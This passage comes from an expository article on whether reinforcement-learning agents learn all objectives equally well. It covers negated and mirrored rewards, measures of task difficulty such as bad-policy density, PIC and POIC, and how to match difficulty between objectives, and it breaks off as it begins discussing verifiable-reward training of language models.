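| Reach a goal | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Move in a given direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Values from a noise generator | 21.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Run in a loop | 67.2 | 46.6 | 13.6 |
| Go to the edges | 60.0 | 23.5 | 2.2 |
| Follow the central corridor | 64.4 | 70.3 | 39.4 |

FRE did best on five of the six rewards, though the path-following scores varied widely between runs. In a simulated kitchen, it scored 66, against 3 for FB and 1 for successor features. But on rewards for the speed of the walker and the cheetah, FB scored 64 and 51, while FRE scored 34 and 20. Neither method was better for every kind of reward, even among rewards that people had designed.

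In the maze, FRE scored lowest on the noise reward. This is the closest any of these tests comes to a structureless reward, but it is still not very close, because simplex noise varies smoothly from place to place. The low score is hard to interpret because the paper reports no separate agent trained on each noise reward to show what score was achievable. The reward may simply be hard to collect, since a method that tried ten ready-made skills in the maze and kept the best one scored only 27.3.

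The other tests use goals, speeds, postures and movements that are meaningful to people. They show that one agent can serve a wide range of useful goals, but no test set here includes a structureless reward. A small maze would be enough to test one. An experimenter could draw an independent random reward for each cell, calculate the best possible return exactly, and compare the general agent's normalised score with that of an agent trained on the same data for that reward alone.

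## Is the opposite of an objective as easy to learn as the original?

If an agent's competence did not depend on its goal, it should do as well on the opposite of an objective as on the original. Nobody can test every reward function, but a pair of opposites is easy to set up. The result depends on which kind of opposite the experimenter chooses.

A negated objective multiplies the original reward by −1 in every state. A mirrored objective keeps the form of the reward but applies it to the opposite behaviour. On the five-by-five grid, the negated corner reward is −1 in the north-east corner and 0 everywhere else, so the agent only has to stay out of one cell. A mirrored version puts the reward of 1 in the south-west corner, so the agent has to reach that corner and stay there.

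### What the minus sign changes

For any fixed policy π, negating the reward just changes the sign of every value:

Q-function of π under −r = −(Q-function of π under r)

Both rewards would therefore be equally hard to learn for an agent that only had to estimate these values. Nonzero rewards occur at the same times, the two value functions contain the same high and low frequencies, and a set of 50 features captures the same share of each function.

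The two problems separate when the agent tries to improve its policy. The best return on the negated objective is the worst return on the original with its sign changed, so an agent trained on the negated objective is searching for the worst policy for the original. How hard that is depends on how common very bad policies are compared with very good ones. A rough indicator is the random policy's position between the worst and best possible returns:

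p = (random policy's return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

Under the negated objective, the position is exactly 1 − p.

| Objective | Random policy's position, original | Random policy's position, negated |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at Pong | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Corner reward on the grid | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Closeness reward on the grid | 37% | 63% |

In Pong, an Atari version of table tennis, the agent gets 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21. Atari researchers usually put the random policy's average score at −20.7, which means it wins about one point every three games. If the objective is negated, the same policy averages 20.7, close to the maximum of 21.

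Suppose one agent trains on the original objective and another on its opposite, and both reach a return of 20. The first has learned to follow the ball and hit it past the computer's paddle, while the second does worse than random play. Their normalised scores of 0.98 and −2.3 reflect this difference, but their returns do not.

Equal normalised scores for winning and losing at Pong are no evidence of equal competence. If an agent trained to win and an agent trained to lose both reach a return of 21, both have a normalised score of 1. However, the first has improved on random play by 41.7 points and the second by 0.3, and the second may have learned only to keep its paddle away from the ball. Normalised scores for losing are also very sensitive to the estimate of random play. If random play averaged a Pong score of −20.6 instead of −20.7, the available improvement on the negated objective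 would grow by a third, from 0.3 points to 0.4.

### When the opposite is equally hard, or harder

Opposites can't be easier to learn in general, because negating an objective twice restores the original. A researcher who started with losing at Pong as the objective would find its opposite, winning, much harder. Losing seems like the easy opposite only because people usually design rewards for outcomes that rarely happen by accident, which makes the opposite outcomes common.

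Structureless rewards have no such bias. If each state's reward comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, a reward function r and its negation −r are equally likely. Any algorithm therefore does exactly as well on average on the negated rewards as on the originals, although for a particular r, one of the two may still be harder to learn than the other.

The difficulty of losing also depends on the opponent. An agent that tries to get checkmated at chess can rely on an opponent that plays to win to deliver the mate. If the opponent also tries to get checkmated, the agent has to leave it only legal moves that give checkmate, which chess players call a selfmate. This takes planning, so losing is no longer obviously easier than winning. But changing the opponent also changes the dynamics of the environment, so the reward is not the only difference.

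For some rewards, the negated and mirrored objectives are equivalent. On the grid, a cell's distances to the north-east and south-west corners always add up to eight moves. The negated closeness reward therefore equals the closeness reward for the south-west corner minus 1, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy. If the agent starts in the centre, the original and negated objectives are the same problem with the board rotated by half a turn, and the random policy's position is 50% in both.

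Even so, the same algorithm may not learn the two objectives equally fast. The negated rewards lie between −1 and 0, so they act like a step penalty and tend to make a Q-learner whose value estimates start at zero explore more systematically. Adding 1 to the negated reward in every cell removes this difference.

A neural network can also break the symmetry if it represents some states more accurately than their mirror images, for example because those states appeared more often in training.

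### Running forwards and backwards

Simulated bodies that run in either direction offer a fairer test than Pong, because the two tasks are mirrored. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes a typical reward for such tasks, which rises linearly with the speed of the body until it reaches a target. If the target were 10 metres per second, the forward reward at velocity v would be

r(v) = min(1, max(0, v/10)).

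If this reward were negated, an agent would receive 0 for standing still or running backwards, and a negative reward for any forward movement. It could therefore get the best possible return, 0, by lying down. To reward backward running, the designer has to mirror the reward by replacing v with −v inside the formula. Negating and mirroring differ because of the lower limit of zero. Without either limit, the reward would be v/10, and its negation would reward backward speed.

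*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) introduced backward versions of several standard running tasks. The TD-MPC2 algorithm learns to predict the rewards and values that follow from its actions, and uses those predictions to plan a short way ahead at every step. It uses the same settings for every task, so nobody tuned it separately for each direction.

*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) reports TD-MPC2's returns on these tasks as a baseline for its own faster method. The cheetah and walker are two-legged bodies that move in a vertical plane, and the hopper has a single leg. The maximum return is 1,000. Each figure is the average of three training runs, given with its 95% confidence interval.

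| Task | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 887 ± 139 | 785 ± 230 |
| Walker, running | 886 ± 2 | 941 ± 18 |
| Walker, walking | 982 ± 0 | 682 ± 1,288 |
| Hopper, hopping | 490 ± 169 | 825 ± 136 |

Neither direction is consistently easier to learn. The cheetah's average was higher forwards, but the intervals from three runs overlap too much to tell whether the difference is real. The walker did slightly better backwards, and the hopper did much better.

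The strangest result is for walking backwards, where TD-MPC2 averaged 682 with a very wide interval. Because returns are limited to between 0 and 1,000, that average and interval are possible only if two runs scored close to the maximum and one scored about 80. TD-MPC2 can therefore learn to walk backwards almost perfectly, but one of its three runs failed. The average alone doesn't distinguish an agent that usually succeeds from one that is always mediocre.

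The ranking also depends on the learner. As part of their faster method, Goh and colleagues trained a small network to copy the actions of TD-MPC2's planner. Without the planner's help, this network scored 515 when the walker ran forwards and 100 when it ran backwards, even though the planner had done better backwards. With the cheetah, the network's average was higher backwards (696 against 450), but the forward scores varied widely between runs. These scores measure how well a network can copy a behaviour, not how easily an agent can discover it, but they do show that one learner can reach a good final score on a task where another does not.

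The comparison is imperfect because the bodies are only roughly symmetric. The walker's feet point forwards and its joints bend further one way than the other, and the cheetah's front and back legs differ. For a fair comparison, the forward and backward rewards must also set equally demanding targets. If the hopper needed less speed for full reward when going backwards, it could score higher without hopping any better. The scores alone cannot separate the effects of the body from those of the target speed.

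The returns are also final scores, so one direction could have taken much longer to learn than the other. Still, of the cases considered here, the running tasks are the strongest evidence for roughly equal learnability. In both directions, the agent has to discover a coordinated movement that random twitching does not produce, and TD-MPC2 usually found one. But both goals are useful and closely related, so the results provide little evidence about goals that have less in common.

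### Keeping the inverse reward available

Some experiments test a single agent on both an objective and its opposite. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) studied whether an agent trained on an incomplete reward could still do well on the reward its designers wanted. They used two small gridworlds in which reaching a goal cell earns 1 per step. In Options, the agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person who walks back and forth.

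They compared a plain agent, which followed the best policy for the goal reward, with an agent that also received a penalty for side effects:

reward = goal reward − (0.01 / 20) × sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

Each Qᵢ is the optimal Q-function for one of 20 structureless rewards with values between 0 and 1. The agent therefore incurs a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue those arbitrary goals. The gridworlds are small enough to calculate all 20 Q-functions exactly, so the unequal learnability of the rewards does not affect the penalty.

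The evaluation had two stages. Each agent followed its policy for ten steps without knowing the true reward. From the state it had then reached, the calculation assumed perfect play for the true reward:

score = discounted return over the first ten steps + γ¹⁰ V*(state after ten steps)

The true reward gave 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. Turner and colleagues also calculated scores for the negation of this reward and for 1,000 new structureless rewards. The table gives the penalised agent's score minus the plain agent's.

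| Reward revealed after ten steps | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | +472 | +495 |
| Negated true reward | −2 | −20 |
| Structureless rewards, average | +15.6 | +1.2 |

The penalised agent did far better than the plain agent on the true reward and almost as well on its negation. Turner and colleagues conclude that it remains able to optimise both a reward and its inverse, which gives designers more room to correct a badly specified objective. On structureless rewards, it beat the plain agent in 78% of draws in Options but only 49% in Damage, and the researchers were unsure why the two environments differed.

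Neither agent learned the negated reward. After the tenth step, a solver supplied the best possible play, so the score measures which outcomes an agent can still reach. It doesn't measure how much experience an agent needs to learn to reach them, so the result isn't evidence that a reward and its negation are equally easy to learn.

The numbers point to a large asymmetry between the two objectives. With a discount factor of 0.996, a penalty of 2 at every future step adds up to 500, which probably explains the gaps of 472 and 495. Once the crate is in the corner, no later action can remove it, so a single mistake permanently lowers the true reward. Under the negated reward, the side effect is desirable, and an agent that hasn't caused it yet can do so later and lose only a few steps of reward. Mistakes would therefore do much more harm under the true reward to an agent learning by trial and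 error with no chance to restart.

### Asking one agent for a low return

In principle, an agent that can obtain any requested return could serve an objective and its negation equally well. Its user would ask for a very high return in one case and a very low one in the other. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that take such requests. The network receives the current state together with a command to obtain a return R in the next h steps, and outputs a probability for each action. It learns from recorded episodes to approximate the following fraction:

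B(a, s, R, h) = (stretches of h steps from s with return R that began with a) / (all stretches of h steps from s with return R)

The method turns reinforcement learning into prediction of past actions. A failed episode is an example of how to obtain a low return, so the network can in principle learn from failures as well as successes. But Srivastava and colleagues found it hard to make the network respond to the command. Results were very inconsistent when they added the command to the inputs, so they had to let the command change the network's weights or scale its internal signals.

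They tested the agents on LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad. An agent loses 100 points for crashing and earns 100 for landing safely, with smaller penalties during the flight that depend on how far the craft is from a good landing. After training, they gave one agent a range of commands and averaged its returns over 100 episodes for each. The correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98.

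The agent could produce poor landings on request even though training favoured high returns. It kept only its best episodes and mostly requested returns at or above their average, so it had seen poor landings mainly at the start of training.

Not every agent commanded to obtain a particular return did so. In a version of LunarLander that withholds all rewards until the end of the episode, one agent obtained a return above 200, which counts as solving the task, for most of the returns requested. Its return fell only when the requested return was very low. Another agent, which differed only in its random seed, obtained returns close to those requested.

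Some low returns are also impossible. In TakeCover, the agent earns 1 for every step it survives while monsters shoot fireballs at it. Srivastava and colleagues report that no agent can get a return below 200, because the threat takes time to build up. If an agent is commanded to get a return of 50 and survives for 200 steps, it misses the target because of the environment, not because it failed to learn.

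An agent can learn to obtain both high and low returns without the two being equally easy to learn. In LunarLander, early random flights give the agent plenty of examples of crashing, so it does not need to discover how to fail, while learning to land well takes far more practice. An intermediate return is more demanding than a minimal one, because the agent has to control how well it does. However, aiming for a particular return is a different objective from both the original and its negation.

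An experimenter could test this directly with the same method by training a second agent that keeps its worst episodes and requests returns at or below their average, then comparing how much experience the two agents need. The test would be informative only in an environment where the lowest returns are as rare under random play as the highest.

### The language model with the wrong sign

OpenAI produced an opposite objective by accident in 2019. In the work described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers used reinforcement learning to make a language model write text that people would prefer, such as continuations with a positive tone. The training objective combined a reward for preferred text with a penalty for drifting away from the model's original way of writing:

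objective = r − β × KL

Here r is the reward, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for a text have moved from the original model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They note that this would usually produce incoherent text. Negating the entire objective, for example, gives −r + β × KL, which pays the model for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the drift still counted against the model. The objective it actually optimised was, in effect,

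−r − β × KL.

The model learned to write fluent text with a negative tone. The researchers called the output "maximally bad" and found it remarkable that it was not gibberish.

The bug flipped a sign, but the resulting objective is closer to a mirrored one than a negated one, because the bug reversed the target tone and kept the requirement to write natural text. That requirement kept the model near behaviour it had already learned from human writing, which includes plenty of unpleasant text. At the start of training, both tones were easier for the model to reach than winning is for a Pong player that moves at random.

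The bug is good evidence that the same training method could teach the opposite objective. It is weaker evidence that the two objectives were equally easy to learn, because it was an accident rather than a controlled comparison. A controlled comparison would train both versions from the same starting model, with the same β, and measure how fast each improved on its own reward.

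## How can the difficulty of two objectives be matched?

Suppose an agent reaches a normalised score of 0.9 on one objective and 0.5 on another. The gap might mean that the agent's competence depends on the goal, or only that the researcher happened to pick an easy goal and a hard one. Comparing equally difficult objectives would show which explanation is right, but that requires a measure of difficulty, and choosing one poses a dilemma.

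Matching two objectives by how fast the tested agent learns them guarantees an equal result. The agent will be equally competent at both after the same amount of training, even if almost every other pair of objectives is unequal. A measure of difficulty that does not depend on the agent does not guarantee the result, but it requires evidence that objectives with the same calculated difficulty take real agents about equally long to learn. Without that evidence, an unequal result may only mean that the matching failed.

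Psychologists who design tests usually accept the circular option. As Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, explains, they generally estimate how hard a question is from earlier results in the same population, not from a theory of what makes it hard. A common model gives the probability that a person of ability θ answers correctly as

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

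where c is the chance of guessing correctly, a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people, and b is the difficulty. By definition, b is the ability at which the probability is halfway between c and 1. This works well for comparing people who answer the same questions. Goal-agnostic competence requires the opposite comparison, between different questions for the same agent, so it can't take the difficulty of the questions from that agent's answers.

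A compromise is to estimate difficulty from other agents' results. This is circular again if those agents closely resemble the tested agent, and may be inaccurate if they don't. For example, in Laidlaw and colleagues' environments with random repeated actions, the learning times of PPO and DQN had a correlation of only 0.48.

### Distances and gaps

In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, Conserva and Rauber (2022) divide difficulty into two parts. Visitation complexity is the effort of reaching all the states, and estimation complexity is the effort of working out a good policy from the data collected there.

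The diameter measures visitation complexity. It is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, for an agent that takes the best route:

D = max over pairs s, s′ of [ min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′ ]

The five-by-five grid has a diameter D of 8. The formula for D doesn't include the reward, so D is the same for any two objectives in the same environment, even reaching a corner and staying out of it. The diameter can help a researcher choose between environments but not between rewards.

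For estimation complexity, one can use the suboptimality gap, which is the loss from taking action a once and playing perfectly afterwards:

Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

The usual measure is the sum of 1/Δ(s, a) over all actions with a nonzero gap. It depends on the reward, but it gives a small gap the same weight in a state that the agent can hardly reach as in the starting state. Like the action gap, it depends on the units of reward. A coin-flip reward has only zero gaps, so its sum is zero and it looks easier than any real objective. Conserva and Rauber point out that when all the gaps are tiny, the sum is huge, yet finding a nearly optimal policy is easy because every mistake loses little reward.

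Conserva and Rauber compared both measures, the diameter and the sum over gaps, with the regret of a near-optimal learning algorithm tuned separately for each environment. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. In empty gridworlds, they raised the probability that the environment replaces the agent's action with a random one. The diameter rose faster than the regret because it does not account for values becoming easier to estimate when actions matter less. When they enlarged the grid, the diameter rose more slowly than the regret. The sum over gaps underestimated the effect of states becoming harder to reach.

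One proposed standard for better measures is completeness. A measure is complete if, whenever it rates one environment harder than another, a near-optimal algorithm also does worse there. None of the surveyed measures meets this standard. One that weights the gaps by how easily an agent can reach each state comes closer, but nobody knows how to calculate it efficiently. The effective horizon is another candidate, but it predicted the effect of changing only the reward much less well than differences between environments.

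### The share of good policies

A different approach is to ask how rare success is. The bad-policy density is the fraction of all deterministic policies whose value in the starting state is at or below a threshold τ:

BPD = (number of deterministic policies with V(start) ≤ τ) / (number of deterministic policies)

Counting bad policies distinguishes an objective from its negation, which the diameter does not. In the corridor where the goal is 20 moves ahead and one of the two actions in each cell sends the agent back to the start, exactly one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) policies reaches the goal. Suppose a policy is bad if it scores below a threshold halfway between success and failure. Then all but one of the policies are bad when the goal reward is positive, and only one is bad when it is negative.

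In the same corridor, adding a step penalty makes Q-learning far faster but does not change the density, because the same single policy is still the best one. *Bad-Policy Density* acknowledges that a shaped reward may have the same density and be dramatically easier to learn. Potential-based shaping never changes the density, provided that the threshold moves with the reward, because it shifts the starting value of every policy by the same amount.

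The choice of threshold τ is also somewhat arbitrary, and two objectives may match at one threshold but not at another. Setting τ at the same normalised score for both objectives at least removes the effect of units. Computing the density is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. Even the five-by-five grid has 4^25 deterministic policies, or about 10^15. A random sample gives a rough estimate, but it is least useful where success is rarest. In the corridor, a sample of 10,000 policies would have a 99% chance of containing no good one.

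A neural network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so researchers have to sample them. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of three very small networks and ran each set for 20 episodes without training. If a fraction p of the sampled networks reaches a given score, finding one that does by random guessing takes 1/p guesses on average.

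In CartPole, more than 3% of the simplest networks solved the task, so about 30 guesses would be enough. In MountainCar, nearly all of them got the lowest possible score. But p depends on the network as well as the task. In a version of MountainCar with continuous controls, where 90 counts as a solution, the best of 10,000 networks without hidden layers scored about 0, while the best with two hidden layers scored 96. Oller and colleagues leave open how well their results predict the performance of algorithms that learn.

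### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, turn random weight guessing into a single number. They use Shannon entropy, written H, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. It is 0 for a quantity that never varies and 1 bit for a fair coin. If Θ stands for the randomly drawn weights and R for the return of an episode, the policy information capacity is

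PIC = H(R) − average over θ of H(R | Θ = θ).

The first term is high if returns vary widely across all episodes of all policies. The second is low if each policy's return barely changes from episode to episode. PIC is therefore high when the choice of policy determines the return, and Furuta and colleagues argue that such tasks are easier. Suppose half of all policies always earn 1 and the other half always earn 0. Returns of 0 and 1 are equally likely if the policy is unknown, but knowing the policy makes the return certain, so PIC is 1 bit. If a coin flip decides the return under every policy, knowing the policy does not help predict the return, and PIC is 0.

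The second measure, policy-optimal information capacity, replaces the return with a variable O that is 1 if the episode was optimal and 0 if it was not:

POIC = H(O) − average over θ of H(O | Θ = θ)

probability that O = 1 = exp((R − R_max) / η)

Here R_max is the highest return, and η sets how quickly the probability falls as the return drops below R_max. Furuta and colleagues choose the η that maximizes POIC.

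Entropy depends on how often each return occurs, not on whether it is high or low, so an objective and its negation always have the same PIC. Winning and losing at Pong would count as equally difficult, even though random play is already almost perfect at losing. Furuta and colleagues note that the exponential in POIC tends to favour maximising returns over minimising them, but POIC can still give an easy task and a hard one the same score. Suppose that, in a deterministic environment, every policy either always succeeds and earns 1 or always fails and earns 0. POIC is 0.08 bits whether 1% or 99% of random policies succeed, even though finding a successful policy takes about a hundred guesses in the first case and about one in the second.

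The measures nevertheless did fairly well in their original tests. Furuta and colleagues trained a range of algorithms (23 on the simplest tasks) on 12 standard control tasks and averaged the normalised scores. POIC correlated at 0.81 with these averages, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the returns. PIC did worse than POIC. Another test is closer to the present problem because it changed only the reward. For a simulated arm and a maze, they wrote 16 reward functions based on the distance to the goal and trained PPO on each. Both PIC and POIC correlated positively with PPO's scores, and the correlations were statistically significant. However, all 16 rewards expressed the same goal, so the test did not compare different goals.

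### Robot arms that contradict the measures

In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested PIC and POIC on tasks whose order of difficulty they already knew. In each task, a robot arm on a flat surface has to move its tip to a random target within 50 steps. One arm has a single 1-metre link, another has a single 1.65-metre link, and the third has two links totalling 1.65 metres. The extra joint makes the arm harder to control, and a longer link turns the same error in joint angle into a larger error at the tip.

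Each arm had a dense and a sparse reward. The dense reward was the negative squared distance to the target, minus a penalty for effort. The sparse reward was 0 within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 everywhere else. As expected, soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, learned fastest with the short single link and slowest with two links, and it learned faster with dense rewards than with sparse ones. With two links and sparse rewards, it failed unless the researchers added a technique that treats failed attempts as successes at reaching other targets.

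Higher values in the table should mean easier tasks.

| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC × 1,000, dense | POIC × 1,000, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | 4.01 | 0.085 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.15 | 0.071 | 4.11 | 1.20 |
| Two links, 1.65 m | 4.20 | 0.046 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

With dense rewards, PIC reverses the true order of difficulty, ranking the two-link arm easiest. POIC correctly ranks it hardest but puts the two single-link arms in the wrong order. With sparse rewards, both measures rank all three arms correctly. When the two rewards are compared on the same arm, POIC correctly rates the dense reward as easier for the single-link arms. For the two-link arm, however, it rates the sparse reward as easier, although the algorithm could not learn with that reward unaided. When Nkhumise and colleagues put an obstacle in the two-link arm's way, learning slowed,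 yet POIC rose above its value for every other dense task.

They suggest that random weights cover only a fixed region of possible policies, which may contain few good ones, whereas a learning agent moves through the space as it improves. The measures also don't account for how hard the environment is to explore. Part of the problem with PIC may be statistical. The estimate sorts returns into 100,000 bins but uses only 500 episodes per policy, which makes each policy's returns look more predictable than they are. This inflates PIC much more for dense rewards, whose returns can take almost any value, than for sparse ones, whose returns can take only 51 values over 50 steps.

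The experiment is limited to three arms and one learning algorithm, and its dense and sparse rewards express slightly different goals, since only the dense one penalizes effort. But a researcher matching two objectives by PIC or POIC would need the measures to work in simple cases like this one.

### Measures that ignore what the agent sees

The bad-policy density, the diameter and the gaps are all computed from a table of states, so the criticism by Conserva and colleagues applies to them too. In their experiments with Pharos, a library they built for this purpose, DQN in small gridworlds did worse with images than with lists of numbers, but it did better with images in versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout.

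They then used linear regression to predict DQN's regret from the diameter, the suboptimality gaps and the "effective horizon", which they do not define in the main text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in regret that each regression explains.

| Data in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| All environments, both kinds of observation | 0.09 |
| Images only | 0.3 |
| Lists of numbers only | 0.6 |
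| Frozen Lake (small grids with holes) | 0.96 |
| Breakout | 0.92 |
| Freeway | 0.67 |
| Simple grids | 0.42 |

Across all environments, the measures explain almost nothing. Conserva and Rauber's earlier results with deep agents were more encouraging, but they came from the easy case, in which the agent observed a vector that uniquely identified each state, such as the state's coordinates.

The better fits within single kinds of environment offer some hope for matching, since two objectives in one environment share their dynamics and observations. However, those regressions also included the type of observation as a predictor, and for Freeway it was the only predictor that mattered. The versions of each environment also differed in features such as size and speed, so the results don't show that the measures can distinguish between two rewards. Shared observations can also favour one reward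 over another. For example, an image may make a large object's position obvious and a small object's position hard to detect, which would favour a reward that depends on the large object.

### A comparison that a researcher could run

No existing measure can show that two objectives are equally hard, but a researcher can remove the known sources of unfairness from the comparison one at a time and see what difference remains.

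The best starting point is an environment with symmetric dynamics, such as the five-by-five grid with the agent starting in the centre. Rewards in opposite corners then have the same distances, gaps and share of good policies, so any difference in learning comes from the learner or from chance. Equal results here are not evidence of goal-agnostic competence, because symmetry makes them almost inevitable. Symmetric tests are useful for calibration, because they show how large a difference the experiment produces when the objectives are equally difficult. Few interesting pairs of goals are symmetric, and even running forwards and running backwards are only approximately symmetric.

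For goals that are not mirror images, the researcher can shuffle one reward function across the states. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) describes such a permutation as swapping which states get which rewards, and calls the set of all permutations of a reward function its orbit. Every reward function in the orbit has the same values, each appearing the same number of times. For example, the closeness reward on the grid averages 0.5 over the 25 cells in any arrangement. If agents learn the original faster than the shuffled versions, the reward's units and sparsity cannot be the reason.

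Shuffling does not control where the rewards end up. A reward in the corner could move right next to the start, so the researcher needs many shuffles and should report the spread of results. Shuffles also do not produce an even mixture of behaviours. The same paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, for most permutations of any reward function, the best policy seeks power, which roughly means that it keeps many outcomes within reach.

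Each objective then needs its own reference points. In a small environment, a planning algorithm that knows the dynamics can compute the best possible return and the random policy's return exactly. Scaling scores between these two returns removes differences in how much there is to gain. Equal scores may still not be equally hard to reach, because going from 0.8 to 0.9 may take one small adjustment under one reward and a new skill under another.

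Large environments need a substitute for the best possible return. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses the average return in the recorded data that its agents learn from, and takes the lower reference from 100 runs of a random policy. A score of 1 then means that the agent performs as well as whoever produced the data, who may have been much better at one objective than at the other. Using the tested agent's own best result as the reference brings back the earlier dilemma, because every objective ends with a score of 1.

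Tuning can also favour one objective. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms have many settings, such as the step size, and *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no step size that lets DQN solve even a majority of its test environments. Using the same settings for both objectives would therefore be unfair to one of them. Omi and colleagues found that tuning reversed the ranking of two well-known algorithms over 49 datasets, and an untuned comparison between objectives could be wrong in the same way.

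Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings, from the same range, for each objective. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend doing this in two stages. The researcher first tests each setting in several runs, widening the range if the best setting is at its edge, and then runs the main experiment with the chosen settings. The range may still not suit both objectives. Years of work on ordinary benchmarks have shaped the usual ranges and the algorithms, so a structureless reward may need settings that researchers wouldn't think to try. The search also uses experience, and Oller and colleagues note that reports of learning speed often don't count that experience.

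Finally, the researcher should compare whole learning curves, not just final scores. Patterson and colleagues use a fixed number of steps, because agents can get very different amounts of experience from the same number of episodes. This matters for opposite objectives because an agent that tries to survive plays longer episodes than one that tries to die. They summarise each curve by its average height, so an agent that learns earlier gets a higher score. In their 30 runs of one simple algorithm in one maze, the best and worst results differed widely, so a handful of runs per objective is not enough.

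Repeating the comparison with several algorithms would show whether a difference is specific to one of them. It would not reveal a bias that they all share, such as the tendency of ordinary networks to learn smooth functions. If the environment is small enough, adding a tabular learner would help show whether the difference comes from such a bias.

### How the verdict can change

In a hypothetical example, an agent trains separately on objectives A and B for a million steps each. A planner finds that random play earns 40 on A and 5 on B, and that the best possible returns are 90 and 45.

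| Training steps | Return on A | Return on B | Normalised score on A | Normalised score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 250,000 | 58 | 7 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 500,000 | 60 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 750,000 | 60 | 21 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 37 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

By final return, the agent is much better at A. After normalisation, it is twice as good at B, because random play would have earned two-thirds of its return on A. The average over the four later measurements is again higher for A (0.39) than for B (0.34), because the agent made most of its progress on A early and then stopped improving.

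Now suppose there is no planner, and the best return that anyone has seen on A is 65. The agent's final score on A becomes (60 − 40) / (65 − 40) = 0.80, the same as its score on B, even though the agent has not changed. A claim that it is equally competent at both objectives would depend entirely on a poor estimate of the highest achievable return on A.

### Should difficulty be matched at all?

One objection to matching difficulty at all is that difficulty is part of the finding. If agents end up less capable when they train on harder goals, then their competence depends on the goal because of its difficulty, and comparing only equally hard goals hides this. Similarly, comparing only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs would hide some of smoking's effect on lifespan. On this view, researchers should draw a broad sample of objectives, report how well agents do on each, and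 treat the variation in performance as the result.

This objection is convincing for difficulty that belongs to the goal itself, such as how few policies achieve it, but less so for difficulty that comes from how a designer wrote the reward or ran the experiment. Units, a missing step penalty and unequal tuning can all make one goal look harder than another, and a reader who wants to know about the goals themselves would want these effects removed.

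However, the two kinds of difficulty are hard to separate. A goal's own difficulty could be defined as the learning time under the most helpful reward that keeps the same best policies, but the definition has to limit what the designer may know. It could allow a step penalty, for example, but not a map of distances to the goal. Without such a limit, nearly every goal would count as easy, because a reward shaped with the ideal potential already contains the solution.

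Matching is still needed to answer the narrower question of whether anything about a goal besides its difficulty affects how fast agents learn it. Agents might learn goals that make sense to people faster than arbitrary goals that random policies achieve just as rarely, perhaps because researchers developed the algorithms on sensible goals.

A researcher could train agents on several hundred objectives in one small environment, report the full spread of normalised scores, and then group the objectives by the share of policies that reach a given score, such as 0.9. If scores vary widely overall but hardly at all within the groups, the rarity of good policies accounts for most of the inequality between objectives. If they vary just as much within the groups, the inequality comes from something this grouping does not capture, such as how smooth or delayed the reward is.

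## Does pretraining change which rewards a language model can learn?

A robot or game-playing agent usually starts reinforcement learning with random weights, so it acts more or less at random at first. A language model has already been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Its initial policy can already write sentences, code and solutions to maths problems, and it gives almost every other sequence of tokens a negligible probability.

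Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains such a model on questions whose answers a program can check. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual procedure. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and the program gives a reward of 1 to those with the right final answer and 0 to the others. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each response with its group:

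advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

This reward is sparse and comes at the end of a response that may be thousands of tokens long, so a network with random weights would practically never earn it. How much a pretrained model can learn from it depends on how often the model already succeeds. If it answers a question correctly half the time, nearly every group of 16 responses contains both right and wrong answers, but if it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, only about 1.6% of groups contain a right one. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found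 that their smaller models solved none of a set of algorithmic puzzles in 16 tries, so they used only larger models for that part of the study.

### Rewarding coin flips and wrong answers

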